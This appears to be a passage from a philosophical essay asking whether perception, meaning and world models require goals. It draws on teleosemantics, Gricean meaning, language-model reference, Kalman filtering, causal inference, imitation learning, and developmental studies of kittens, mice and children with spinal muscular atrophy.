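Strawson's story doesn't explain why a watcher's inner state is about rain rather than dark clouds, wet skin, or nothing. He thinks only conscious beings can have thoughts that are about things. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) offers an account that requires a history of success but not consciousness.

On Millikan's account, a thing's function is an effect that earlier things of its kind had and that helps explain why the kind has survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. Something can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though nearly all sperm fail to do so.

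A representation needs something that produces it and something that uses it, so a state that no part of any creature had ever used would represent nothing. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the angle and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees watch and fly off. Over many generations, these flights helped the hive when there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance. That is why the dance represents nectar there, and why it is false if the bees find none.

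If Weather Watchers have never been able to move, true beliefs about rain could not have helped their ancestors survive, because nothing the ancestors believed affected what happened to them. Natural selection would not have favoured accurate watchers over inaccurate ones. On Millikan's theory, their states would therefore have no content from selection unless they inherited it from earlier ancestors that moved. Burge would reject the theory for the reason he gave about predator alarms, that accuracy and usefulness do not always go together.

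Millikan's later paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) argues that some representations describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. A bee's dance represents where the nectar is and sends other bees there, and a hen's call to her chicks does the same for food. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what the family does and telling a child to stop. Millikan thinks these representations are more basic than either beliefs or desires, because an animal that stores plain facts needs more elaborate machinery to combine them with separate representations of what to do.

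If she is right, purely descriptive states came late and developed from states that also directed behaviour. But the fact that belief evolved this way wouldn't imply that each new believer must go through the same stages, just as modern printers can make books without first copying them by hand.

Even on this account, having a function is not the same as having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't choose its beats for their expected effect. The difference is clearest when a person's goal conflicts with a function. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception have that desire and aim to avoid pregnancy.

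Training might give functions to parts of an AI system in a similar way. Suppose a state inside the describer tracks where mugs are, and training strengthened it because it made captions more accurate. Later parts of the network use this state to produce answers. The state would then have the function of indicating where a mug is, and it could fail to perform that function even though the describer was not trying to get anything right. An enactivist can reply that the bees' survival depended on their dances, whereas training only changed the network's weights. Millikan's theory requires a history of selection for an effect, and it is debatable whether the survival of a pattern of weights is enough like the survival of a hive to count.

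### Intending to be understood

One sense of "meaning" clearly requires goals. In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice argued that a speaker means something by an utterance only if the speaker intends to produce some effect in a hearer, such as a belief, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to help produce the effect. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of somebody being too familiar with the man's wife and drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it lying on the floor, but the drawing would do so only if he saw that someone was trying to tell him something.

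On Grice's account, meaning something is a goal-directed act. The describer doesn't select its words for their effect on anyone, so it means nothing by them. Grice also hoped to explain what sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean by them. If that succeeds, language couldn't exist unless some creatures had goals, but it wouldn't follow that everyone who understands a sentence must have goals.

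Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other speaker reports that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

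Current language models give sensible advice about bears, but unlike the octopus, they were trained on a great deal of writing about bears. Bender and Koller would say that the models, too, have learned only which words go together.

The octopus is a poor test of whether meaning requires desire. In the story it cuts the cable because it is lonely, so it already has wants, and they don't help it to understand "bear". It lacks any acquaintance with bears, sticks or islands. The describer, by contrast, has learned from photographs of the things it talks about and wants nothing. Bender and Koller's definition also requires a system to work out the speaker's intention, which is different from having intentions of its own.

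### Words that keep their reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) question whether a language model needs acquaintance with things for its words to refer to them. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. For example, a speaker named Lucy has only one belief about the mathematician Peano, and it is false. She still refers to Peano when she uses his name, because she got it from people who used it for him. The text that language models train on also has a history connecting it to people and things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer.

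*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that Lucy also needs the right intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speakers used it for. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Hilary Putnam required similar intentions, and that it remains controversial whether language models could have them.

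The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the link between a name and its bearer. It is less clear that maintaining the link requires an intention. Every printed copy of an encyclopedia entry on Napoleon refers to him, although the printing press has no intentions. But the press copies sentences that a person wrote, while a language model writes new ones, so the comparison may not apply to language models.

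*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) accepts that even new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human writing a model learned from, but argues that new names are harder to explain this way. Suppose someone shows the describer a photograph of a stray cat and asks for a name, and it answers that Biscuit is under the chair. No community has ever called this cat Biscuit, so if the name refers to the cat, the history of the training text can't fully explain how. One possible explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, which an interpretationist like Dennett can grant without supposing that the model is conscious. Another is that the person who asked for the name and goes on using it gives it its reference.

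Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the first solution much further. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they try to free externalism from its assumption that users of language are human. Their later "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that believes, wonders and desires. They argue that people understand chatbots by attributing all these attitudes together, and that the attributions are too reliable for philosophers to dismiss lightly. Because this defence of the meaning of a chatbot's words also attributes desires to it, it doesn't support the idea that meaning and desire can be separated. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument supports that idea better, because it relies on where the words came from and doesn't attribute desires to the model.

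*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests a limit to externalism, which is that inheriting words from people may not be enough for meaning without functions that involve the world, acquired through learning or selection. A base model trained only on text succeeded by predicting words, so it is debatable whether its states have the function of tracking mugs or only the word "mug". The paper also raises the question of what settles the meaning of an ambiguous sentence if nobody intended either reading. If the describer says "The girl is waving at the boy with the flag", either child could have the flag. The internal state that produced the sentence might settle which child it is, since that state may represent the flag in the girl's hand. Without such a state, the sentence might remain ambiguous between the readings English allows.

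### Understanding without asserting

Assertion is an act by an agent, who puts a sentence forward as true, normally so that somebody will believe it, and is answerable if it turns out to be false. Understanding the sentence requires knowing what would make it true. A juror can understand all of a witness's testimony without asserting any of it or caring how the trial ends.

The describer could therefore understand "The mug is behind the laptop" without ever asserting it. Its answer would be more like the reading on a petrol gauge, which can be wrong even though the gauge makes no assertions. People who rely on the describer may treat its answer as an assertion, and doing so may cause few problems in practice, but they or the describer's builders would be responsible for a false answer.

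Much of ordinary understanding, however, goes beyond knowing what a sentence means. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want somebody to shut the window, and a listener who misses this has not fully understood. On Grice's account, listeners have to work out what speakers are trying to do. They can do this without sharing the speaker's desires, just as a detective can work out that a burglar wanted the silver without wanting it too. But the detective has wanted other things. It is harder to say whether a system that had never wanted anything could know what wanting is, perhaps from what people have written about it, than whether it could understand a sentence about a mug.

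## When an estimator can be built without a goal

For one well-studied class of problems, mathematics shows that engineers can design the part of a machine that estimates how things are without knowing what the machine is for. This is a narrower question than whether an estimate counts as a belief if nothing uses it to pursue anything, which philosophers still dispute.

### The separation principle

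Suppose a greenhouse has a slightly unreliable thermometer, and a computer heats or cools the air once an hour. The owner may want 15°C for tomatoes or 8°C for stored bulbs. According to the separation principle of control theory, the best program for this job has two parts. An estimator works out the temperature from the readings, and a controller acts as if that estimate were exactly right. Engineers can design the estimator without knowing what temperature the owner wants, and the controller without knowing how unreliable the thermometer is.

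The principle holds if the system is linear (twice as much heating has twice the effect), the random disturbances follow a bell curve, and the costs are quadratic, so that missing the target by twice as much is four times as bad. The estimator is then a Kalman filter, which repeats the same short calculation after every reading. Say it predicts 10°C with a variance of 4, and the thermometer reads 12°C with a noise variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the difference:

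fraction = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6

The remaining variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The calculation doesn't use the owner's target, so the estimate is 11.6 for both tomatoes and bulbs.

The target matters only when the controller chooses how far to change the temperature. If the change is *u* degrees, the expected squared distance from the target is (11.6 + *u* − target)² + 0.8. The 0.8 comes from uncertainty about the temperature and is the same for every *u*, so it doesn't affect the choice. If power costs nothing, the controller should heat by 3.4 degrees for the tomatoes or cool by 3.6 for the bulbs.

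With other cost functions, the controller may need more than a single number. If seedlings die below 10°C, it needs the probability that the greenhouse is already that cold, which is about 4%. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a more general separation, in which the estimator passes on the whole probability distribution and the controller uses it to choose an action. The estimator still does not need a goal to compute that distribution.

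The separation principle is harder to prove than the greenhouse suggests. Readings affect actions and actions affect later readings, so a proof has to show that no way of acting could extract more information from the data. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early authors often just assumed this. The difficulty doesn't arise when there is a delay between reading and acting, as in the greenhouse. For continuous control, Georgiou and Lindquist prove the principle for feedback loops whose equations have exactly one solution for each possible course of the noise, even when disturbances arrive in sudden jumps.

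The estimator does need a record of the actions taken. If the heater adds 3 degrees, the next prediction should be 14.6. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a known action drops out of the estimation error because it changes the real system and the filter's prediction by the same amount. An unrecorded action changes only the real system, so it adds to the error. Suppose draughts add enough uncertainty each hour to bring the variance back up to 4. If the heater adds 3 degrees that the filter has no record of, and the thermometer reads 14.6, the estimate will be only 14.0. If this happens every hour, the estimate will eventually lag by an average of 0.75 degrees.

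Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, argue that modular theories of the mind resemble this two-part design, with perception as the estimator and action as the controller. They simulated a program that had to bring a block to rest at a chosen point on a frictionless surface. A Kalman filter with a separate controller did this from five random starting positions. But when an outside force that the program had no information about began to push the block, the block drifted from the target and the filter's estimates became inaccurate.

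Their alternative uses active inference, with a single model for both estimation and action. The model predicts that an imaginary spring will pull the block towards the target, and the program pushes the block to make this prediction come true. The program copes with the unknown force without a record of its own pushes. They show that in this simple case it works the same way as integral control, an old engineering technique in which the correction grows for as long as the error lasts.

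The simulation is a fair warning about modular design, since animals often meet forces they have no record of. But the filter went wrong because it lacked information about a force, not because it lacked a goal. An engineer could add the unknown force to what the filter estimates. The active inference program succeeds with a model that includes a nonexistent spring. Such a model may help to stop a block, but it is a doubtful way of reporting the block's position.

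### Actions that gather information

The greenhouse computer's actions changed the temperature but not the quality of the readings. Suppose it also controls a fan, which cools the air and, by mixing it, makes the thermometer respond more strongly to the true temperature. If *c* is the strength of that response, the variance left after a reading is:

1 / (1/4 + *c*²)

This gives a variance of 0.8 when *c* is 1, as before, and about 0.24 when *c* is 2. When *c* is 0, the reading is pure noise and the variance stays at 4. The controller's actions now affect its uncertainty, so it can no longer ignore that uncertainty. It may do better to let the temperature drift from the target for an hour to get a more accurate reading. Control theorists call this dual control, and expected free energy accounts for the same trade-off by assigning a value to information.

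Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* that a controller designed by the separation principle can do very badly in systems of this kind. In some cases the action it chooses cancels the signal exactly, and any small change to that action would lower the total cost. In another case, the sensor responds only when the controller acts. If the first estimate is that the system is already at its target, the controller doesn't act, so the sensor provides no new information and the estimate never changes.

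Even here, Sattar and colleagues show, the Kalman filter remains the best estimator for whatever actions the controller takes. Goals affect which data arrive and how good they are, but not the best estimate from those data. Someone other than the estimator can also choose which data to collect. For example, the describer's user can take a sharper photograph without any request from the describer.

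### What a limited perceiver leaves out

An eye receives far more information than it can pass on, so it has to discard some. Suppose a lookout can send only two signals about four equally common animals: hawks, pigeons, foxes and rabbits. A rabbit would want one signal for hawks and foxes and the other for pigeons and rabbits. A birdwatcher would want one signal for hawks and pigeons and the other for foxes and rabbits. Both codes convey one bit, so we can't tell which is better from the amount of information they convey.

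Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, makes this precise. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the least information a perceiver must retain in a form equivalent to:

*R*(*D*) = minimum of *I*(*X*; *Z*), provided that the average of *d*(*X*, *Z*) is at most *D*

*X* is the state of the world, *Z* is what the perceiver retains, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the number of bits *Z* provides about *X*. The distortion *d* measures how bad it is to have *z* in place of *x*, and *D* is the highest average distortion allowed. To avoid all distortion, the lookout needs one bit if only confusing a dangerous animal with a harmless one counts, and two bits if every confusion counts. The theory does not determine *d*, which *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (2016) calls "user-specified".

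Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, show how much this choice matters. They imagine a pair of neurons that encode two quantities, each with an initial standard deviation of 10. The table lists the uncertainty left by three possible codes, with three different scores for each. Lower scores are better.

| Standard deviations left | Product (lowest means most information) | Sum | Sum of squares |
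|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Each code is best by one of the measures. The code that conveys the most information conveys nothing about the second quantity. Park and Pillow make the same point with a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A code that always narrows the options to two conveys 1 bit and gets half the answers right. A code that picks a single option and is right 80% of the time conveys only 0.96 bits, but most students would prefer it.

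Park and Pillow also reanalysed well-known recordings from cells in the blowfly's eye. For forty years, researchers had taken the cells' response to contrast as evidence that the cells maximise information. Park and Pillow found that the data fit better with a code that minimises the square root of the error, so that an error four times as large counts only twice as much.

Of all the ways separation can fail, this one makes perception depend most on a standard for success, because a limited perceiver has no best code until something settles which errors matter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly observes that a model need only capture properties relevant to its purpose. But the perceiver need not have the purpose. Natural selection could have set the blowfly's code, and the describer's developers set its code when they chose what to penalise in training.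 Errors can also be scored by a plain measure of inaccuracy, such as the difference in brightness between a picture and its copy. Park and Pillow's account of the blowfly uses a measure of this kind and doesn't mention food or danger.

### Records that hide causes

Hospital records can mislead even a perceiver with unlimited capacity. Suppose that half of the patients with some disease have a severe form, and that doctors treat 90% of severe cases but only 10% of mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 90% and 80%. The treatment therefore helps both groups. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

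| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

If the records leave out severity, only the bottom row is visible, and the treatment looks harmful. But if everyone were treated, 70% would recover (half of 50% plus half of 90%), compared with 55% if no one were.

A system that learned these records perfectly would predict correctly as long as the doctors carried on as before. For a patient they had treated, it would correctly give a 54% chance of recovery. It would go wrong only when someone used it to decide whom to treat. More records of the same kind would not help, because exactly the same records could come from a disease with no severe form and a treatment that really did cut recovery from 75% to 54%. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and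 Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that observations alone are almost always insufficient to answer every question about the results of intervening.

Treatment and severity went together in the records because the doctors wanted their patients to recover and acted on that. A doctor who learned only from the overall recovery rates of her own patients would make the same mistake, so the problem does not come from the learner's lack of goals.

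Passive data are enough if they include the right information. If the records include severity, one can calculate the recovery rate for each severity group and average the rates, weighting each by the group's share of all patients. This gives the correct 70% and 55%. When a hospital assigns treatment by coin toss, half of the treated patients are severe cases, so the simple comparison gives the same figures. Text contains many reports of such trials, as well as explanations, such as a note that a doctor treated someone because the case was severe.

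### Learning how to experiment by watching

Reading about past experiments might also teach a system how to run new ones. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) with a neural network that learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. Each round had five variables with new causal links between them. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what else changed and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

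In the training records, D never affected E. The researchers then gave the network new rounds in which D was a major influence on E, with the task of maximising E. The network experimented, found the link, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far or relying on correlations. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training.

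Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, an object was rewarding because it was unique in shape, colour or texture. In training, the rewarding object was unique in all three, so the choices and rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose objects by shape, and likewise for colour and texture. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples involving two of the features, it could find out by experiment that the third was the one that mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

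So a system can learn passively how to discover causes, but to discover new ones it has to intervene or have someone intervene for it. The training data came from experiments run by an expert with goals, and the causal systems were small. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to generally produce more robust strategies.

### Outputs mistaken for evidence

A system that learns from records of experts faces a further problem when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

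Now suppose the model picks box 1 at random, without information about where the prize is. In the records, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The correct prediction is (½ × 1) + (½ × 0) = ½. The model's choice isn't evidence about the boxes because, unlike the expert's, it didn't depend on where the prize was.

The remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which means learning from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues tested this on five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The models imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine. In two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, a model that treated its own choices as evidence ended up mainly choosing a wrong machine. With the remedy, the model ended up mainly choosing the best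 machine in all three runs.

A Kalman filter avoids this mistake by design. It uses the heater's action to predict the next temperature, but doesn't infer from the heating that the greenhouse must have been cold. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the copy of each motor command that the brain is thought to keep, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. A language model has no such safeguard by default, because each word it produces becomes part of its input and is treated the same way as words a person wrote. If it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may continue as if a person had told it so. The describer is less prone to this error because the photograph keeps supplying independent evidence, and the error is small when other evidence is good.

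Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings of experts are not, in general, enough to train a system that avoids this error, because the experts may have known things that the recordings leave out. This is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' results, because their expert in the five-variable task had no inside knowledge and had to find the causal links by experiment, as the network later did. In both cases, the system needs to keep track of which information is its own output and which is outside evidence, and it can do this without wanting the prize.

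### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems show that competent agency requires knowledge, but they don't show that knowledge requires agency. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, a system that keeps making good decisions after a wide range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof works by finding exactly where the system's decision switches under many different changes, because those switching points determine the causal model.

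Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens on 70% of pushes. Someone offers it a choice between two goals for its next 50 pushes, to have the door open at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it must signal its choice with its first action. A competent robot will switch from one goal to the other when *k* is around 35, which reveals that it has learned the 70%, whether or not any part of it represents that number explicitly. In general, if *P* is the true probability of some result of an action and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then:

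|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is the largest proportion by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a probability of 0.7 and a *δ* of 0.1, the estimate must be within about 0.07 of the true value if *n* is 101 and within about 0.02 if *n* is 1,001. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, because it can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

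The original proof assumed that the agent could see everything relevant and never chose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough for the result to hold. These results are much stronger than the older "good regulator theorem". Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller responds in a fixed way to each state, possibly the same way in all of them. People often cite it as proof of a stronger claim, that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

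None of these theorems shows that only agents can have world models. Anyone who can drive a taxi anywhere in a city without a map must know its streets, but many people who know the streets don't drive. Another of Richens and Everitt's theorems even suggests that a world model can be separate from any goal. Given a complete causal model, one can work out the best decisions for any goal someone supplies, provided the model covers the things the goal concerns. A hospital trying to save lives and one trying to save money could use the same model, so the model doesn't have to contain either goal.

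In their 2024 theorem, "agent" also has a broader meaning than "goal-directed agent" does here. The theorem covers decisions that have no effect on the surroundings, and one of their examples is a program that labels data and is scored on accuracy. The describer's situation is close to this. To stay accurate across a wide enough range of changes in lighting, cameras and kitchens, the describer would need causal knowledge of how those things produce photographs, even though it never chooses an answer for its effects.

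## Learning to see and to understand speech without acting

An engineer can give a Kalman filter its model of the greenhouse, but animals and children have to learn much of what seeing and understanding speech require. If they can learn it only by acting, perception and language may be unable to develop without goals, even though a finished estimator can work without a goal. Researchers have studied this by raising animals that could see but had no control over what they saw, and by testing children who could hardly move or speak.

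### The kitten carousel

The most famous of these experiments is by Richard Held, who also ran the prism studies, and Alan Hein. For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), they put ten pairs of kittens, one pair at a time, in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and could walk around and turn freely. Bars and chains linked the harness to a gondola that carried the other kitten along the same path without it walking. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past.

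Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a raised platform across the middle. A patterned surface lies just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. A kitten that uses sight to judge depth will step down on the shallow side. The active kittens did so in all 12 of their trials, which a kitten choosing at random would do in about one of every 4,000 sets of 12. The passive kittens chose the shallow side only about half the time.

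The kittens in the main group spent between 9 and 63 hours in the carousel before the test, or three days to three weeks at three hours a day. Two other passive kittens still performed near chance after 126 hours. Some later accounts say the kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel for eight weeks. That would be 168 hours, more than twice the longest time in the main group, and it makes the passive kittens' failure look more persistent than it was. Passive kittens behaved normally when Held and Hein retested them after letting them move freely in a lit room for 48 hours.

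The visual cliff tests what a kitten does, so it tests what the kitten sees only indirectly. A kitten that steps off on the deep side may not see the depth, or may see it without connecting it to where it puts its feet. The passive kittens' pupils reacted to light and their eyes could follow a moving object, so they were not blind in any ordinary sense. Their quick recovery also suggests that much of their visual system had already developed. But a kitten can learn a good deal in two days, so the recovery doesn't settle whether they had seen depth all along.

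In one of several later experiments by Hein, Held and their colleagues, kittens grew up unable to see their own paws. When lowered towards a surface, they stretched out their legs but could not aim them. They could still use sight to walk about. In another experiment, published in 1970, each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking but failed with the other.

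In the one-eye result, the same kitten passed the test with one eye and failed it with the other, which rules out timidity or listlessness as the reason passive kittens did badly. The result also counts against treating the carousel as evidence about goals, because the kitten had the same goals whichever eye was open. The eyes differed in how closely their view had depended on the kitten's own walking.

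In another of the 1970 experiments, kittens that rode first and walked later needed more hours of walking to learn to stretch out a paw towards a surface than kittens that had walked from the start. This suggests that riding may have taught them something misleading, namely that moving their legs doesn't change what they see, which they then had to unlearn. If so, they failed partly because they had successfully learned, through passive experience, a rule that was true in the gondola but not when they walked.

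### Toy cars

Other laboratories found the carousel result difficult to repeat. Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had not been paying attention, because riding past the same stripes for hours is dull. In 1988 they reported raising kittens that could not walk about but had something to interest them. Some watched toy cars race round a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens avoided the deep side of the cliff, while kittens that had as much light but less to interest them did not.

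The kittens with the toy cars matter more because they could not control the cars. If attention was enough for them, kittens can learn to judge depth without walking or steering. Sensorimotor theorists hold that seeing depends on a practical grasp of how movement changes the view. They often cite the carousel experiment, but Walk's result makes that experiment much weaker support for their theory. They can reply that the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and enactive theorists can add that shifting attention is itself something a learner does.

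Walk's result does not show that kittens can learn without motivation. A kitten watches toy cars because they interest it, probably for much the same reasons that it would chase them. If the carousel's passive kittens failed to learn because they weren't paying attention, that may be because nothing in the carousel interested them. The experiment therefore replaced walking with interest in the explanation, which brings the explanation closer to a motivational architecture than Held and Hein's account was.

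On the other hand, having a purpose and being in control are not always enough. In 1964 Held and Herschel Mikaelian had people wearing prisms wheel themselves around in wheelchairs. They chose where to go, and presumably paid attention to getting there, but they did not adjust to the prisms as walkers did. Held concluded that learners have to make the movements normally linked to the change in what they see. Enactivists expect that the wheelchair users would adjust eventually, and sooner if they were already used to wheelchairs. On either account, the wheelchair users lacked practice with a particular movement.

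### Mice in a virtual corridor

In *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018), Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller did a version of the carousel experiment in which both animals could run. They kept mice in the dark from birth except for six two-hour sessions. In each session, two mice ran on separate treadmills, surrounded by screens that showed a corridor. One mouse's running moved the corridor on both sets of screens, while the other mouse could run freely but had no control over what it saw. Both groups ran about the same amount, so the mice without control were not idle, unlike the passive kittens.

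The researchers then let each mouse control its own corridor and occasionally froze the picture for a second while they recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The freeze produced a response in 865 of 2,259 excitatory neurons (38.3%) in mice that had always had control, compared with 425 of 2,104 (20.2%) in the other mice. When the researchers replayed the same freeze to a mouse that was standing still, neurons in the mice that had always had control showed almost no response on average. In the other mice, the response was about the same whether the mouse was running or not.

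In the first group, then, the neurons were responding to a mismatch between running and seeing, the kind of prediction error that predictive processing requires. Attinger proposes that running excites these neurons while the moving scene inhibits them through other cells. When the scene moves as expected, the excitation and inhibition roughly cancel, much as the copied eye command and the shift of the image do when someone looks to the right. When the scene freezes, the inhibition drops and the neurons fire. Mice whose running had never affected the view had not developed this balance.

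The similarity between the two groups matters just as much for separability. On average, neurons responded about as strongly in one group as in the other, both when the corridor started to move during a replay and when the mouse started to run. So the response to a moving scene developed without any control over the scene, and only combining sight with movement required practice. A separate set of mice without early control learned to steer through a virtual world in six one-hour sessions, and the difference in neural responses between the two groups faded within about eight days of normal experience.

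Later work suggests that first experience has a lasting effect on this skill. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports an experiment that disabled a receptor neurons use to strengthen their connections. The receptor was disabled in the visual cortex of some mice before they had ever seen anything, and of others in adulthood. All of the mice then practised controlling a virtual corridor. In the mice treated early, the response to a frozen picture was about as weak as in mice that had never had control. The mice treated early also did not get better at steering to the end of a corridor for water over seven days of training, and did not correct their course when the scene suddenly turned by 30 degrees. Mice treated as adults learned the task, as did untreated mice that had grown up in the dark.

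Both mouse experiments concern how an animal learns the effect of its own running on what it sees. It would be surprising if an animal could learn that without running. The describer never moves, so it has no such relationship to learn. The results are therefore good evidence that learning to guide movement by sight requires practice in moving, but only weak evidence that learning to recognise a mug requires it too.

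### Children who can hardly move

Noë's reply about paralysed people relies on the practical knowledge they gained from earlier movement, but children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 have had little chance to gain such knowledge. This genetic disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and its first signs appear within six months of birth. Until recently most of these children died within a year or so, but some have lived much longer with help breathing and eating.

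*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 such children, aged 3 to 11, at a Milan clinic. None had received the new drugs for the disease, and none had ever sat up without support. Ten had the most severe forms and had never been able to hold up their heads. Some could not speak at all.

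All 22 children had taken a test in which they chose which of six pieces completed a pattern. The examiner pointed to the pieces one at a time, and the child signalled yes or no with an eye movement, an eyebrow or a sound. Their median IQ on this test was 120, and none scored below 100. Thirteen had also taken a grammar test, in which they heard a sentence, such as a negative or passive one, and picked the matching picture out of four. Their median score was at the 50th percentile for their age. Children with weaker muscles had much poorer speech (a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores), but muscle strength had almost no relation to IQ (0.02) and no clear relation to grammar.

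The 22 children were not a fair sample. The clinic had seen 74 patients, and only 35 met the study's conditions, which included stable health and a reliable way of signalling yes and no. Of those 35, three were left out because their parents had not signed consent forms and ten because their records were incomplete. Four of the remaining children did not take the grammar test because they heard another language at home, and five got too tired or lost concentration. Children who had learned little were more likely to be lost at several of these steps. There was also no control group. The median IQ was 120, high enough to suspect that selection had some effect.

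A few clear cases are enough, though, to show that such learning is possible. Zappa and colleagues' results are good evidence that a child can learn to understand passives and negatives without ever crawling, sitting up alone or handling toys in the usual way. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

*285th ENMC international workshop*, by Gómez-Andrés, Farrar and colleagues, reports less encouraging findings from a 2025 meeting on the disease, attended by 28 experts from 13 countries. Sixteen specialist centres had answered a survey beforehand. Every centre that treated children with type 1 had seen delays in language, social communication or thinking in some of them. Centres typically estimated that about a third were affected, though estimates ranged from 10% to over 70%. Late or limited speech was the most common problem, and understanding of speech seemed relatively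 well preserved.

The word "relatively" is needed because the published results are mixed. Two Italian studies of treated children with type 1 found normal comprehension. But in a German study of children identified by newborn screening, 12 of the 33 tested on comprehension scored below average. Only some of those children had the gene pattern usually linked to type 1.

The delays could have causes other than a lack of movement. These children may also spend months in hospital, go short of oxygen, see few other children and spend a lot of time in front of screens. The missing protein also has a role in the developing brain. Gómez-Andrés and colleagues note unexpected speech delays even in children who started treatment before any symptoms and went on to move almost normally. These delays would be hard to explain if immobility were the main cause, and they suspect that the protein shortage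 before and soon after birth is responsible. They also cite a French study of 12 toddlers with the milder type 2, who can sit but not walk. Being unable to walk did not seem to impair the toddlers' memory for where things were, which is close to the skill the carousel kittens lacked.

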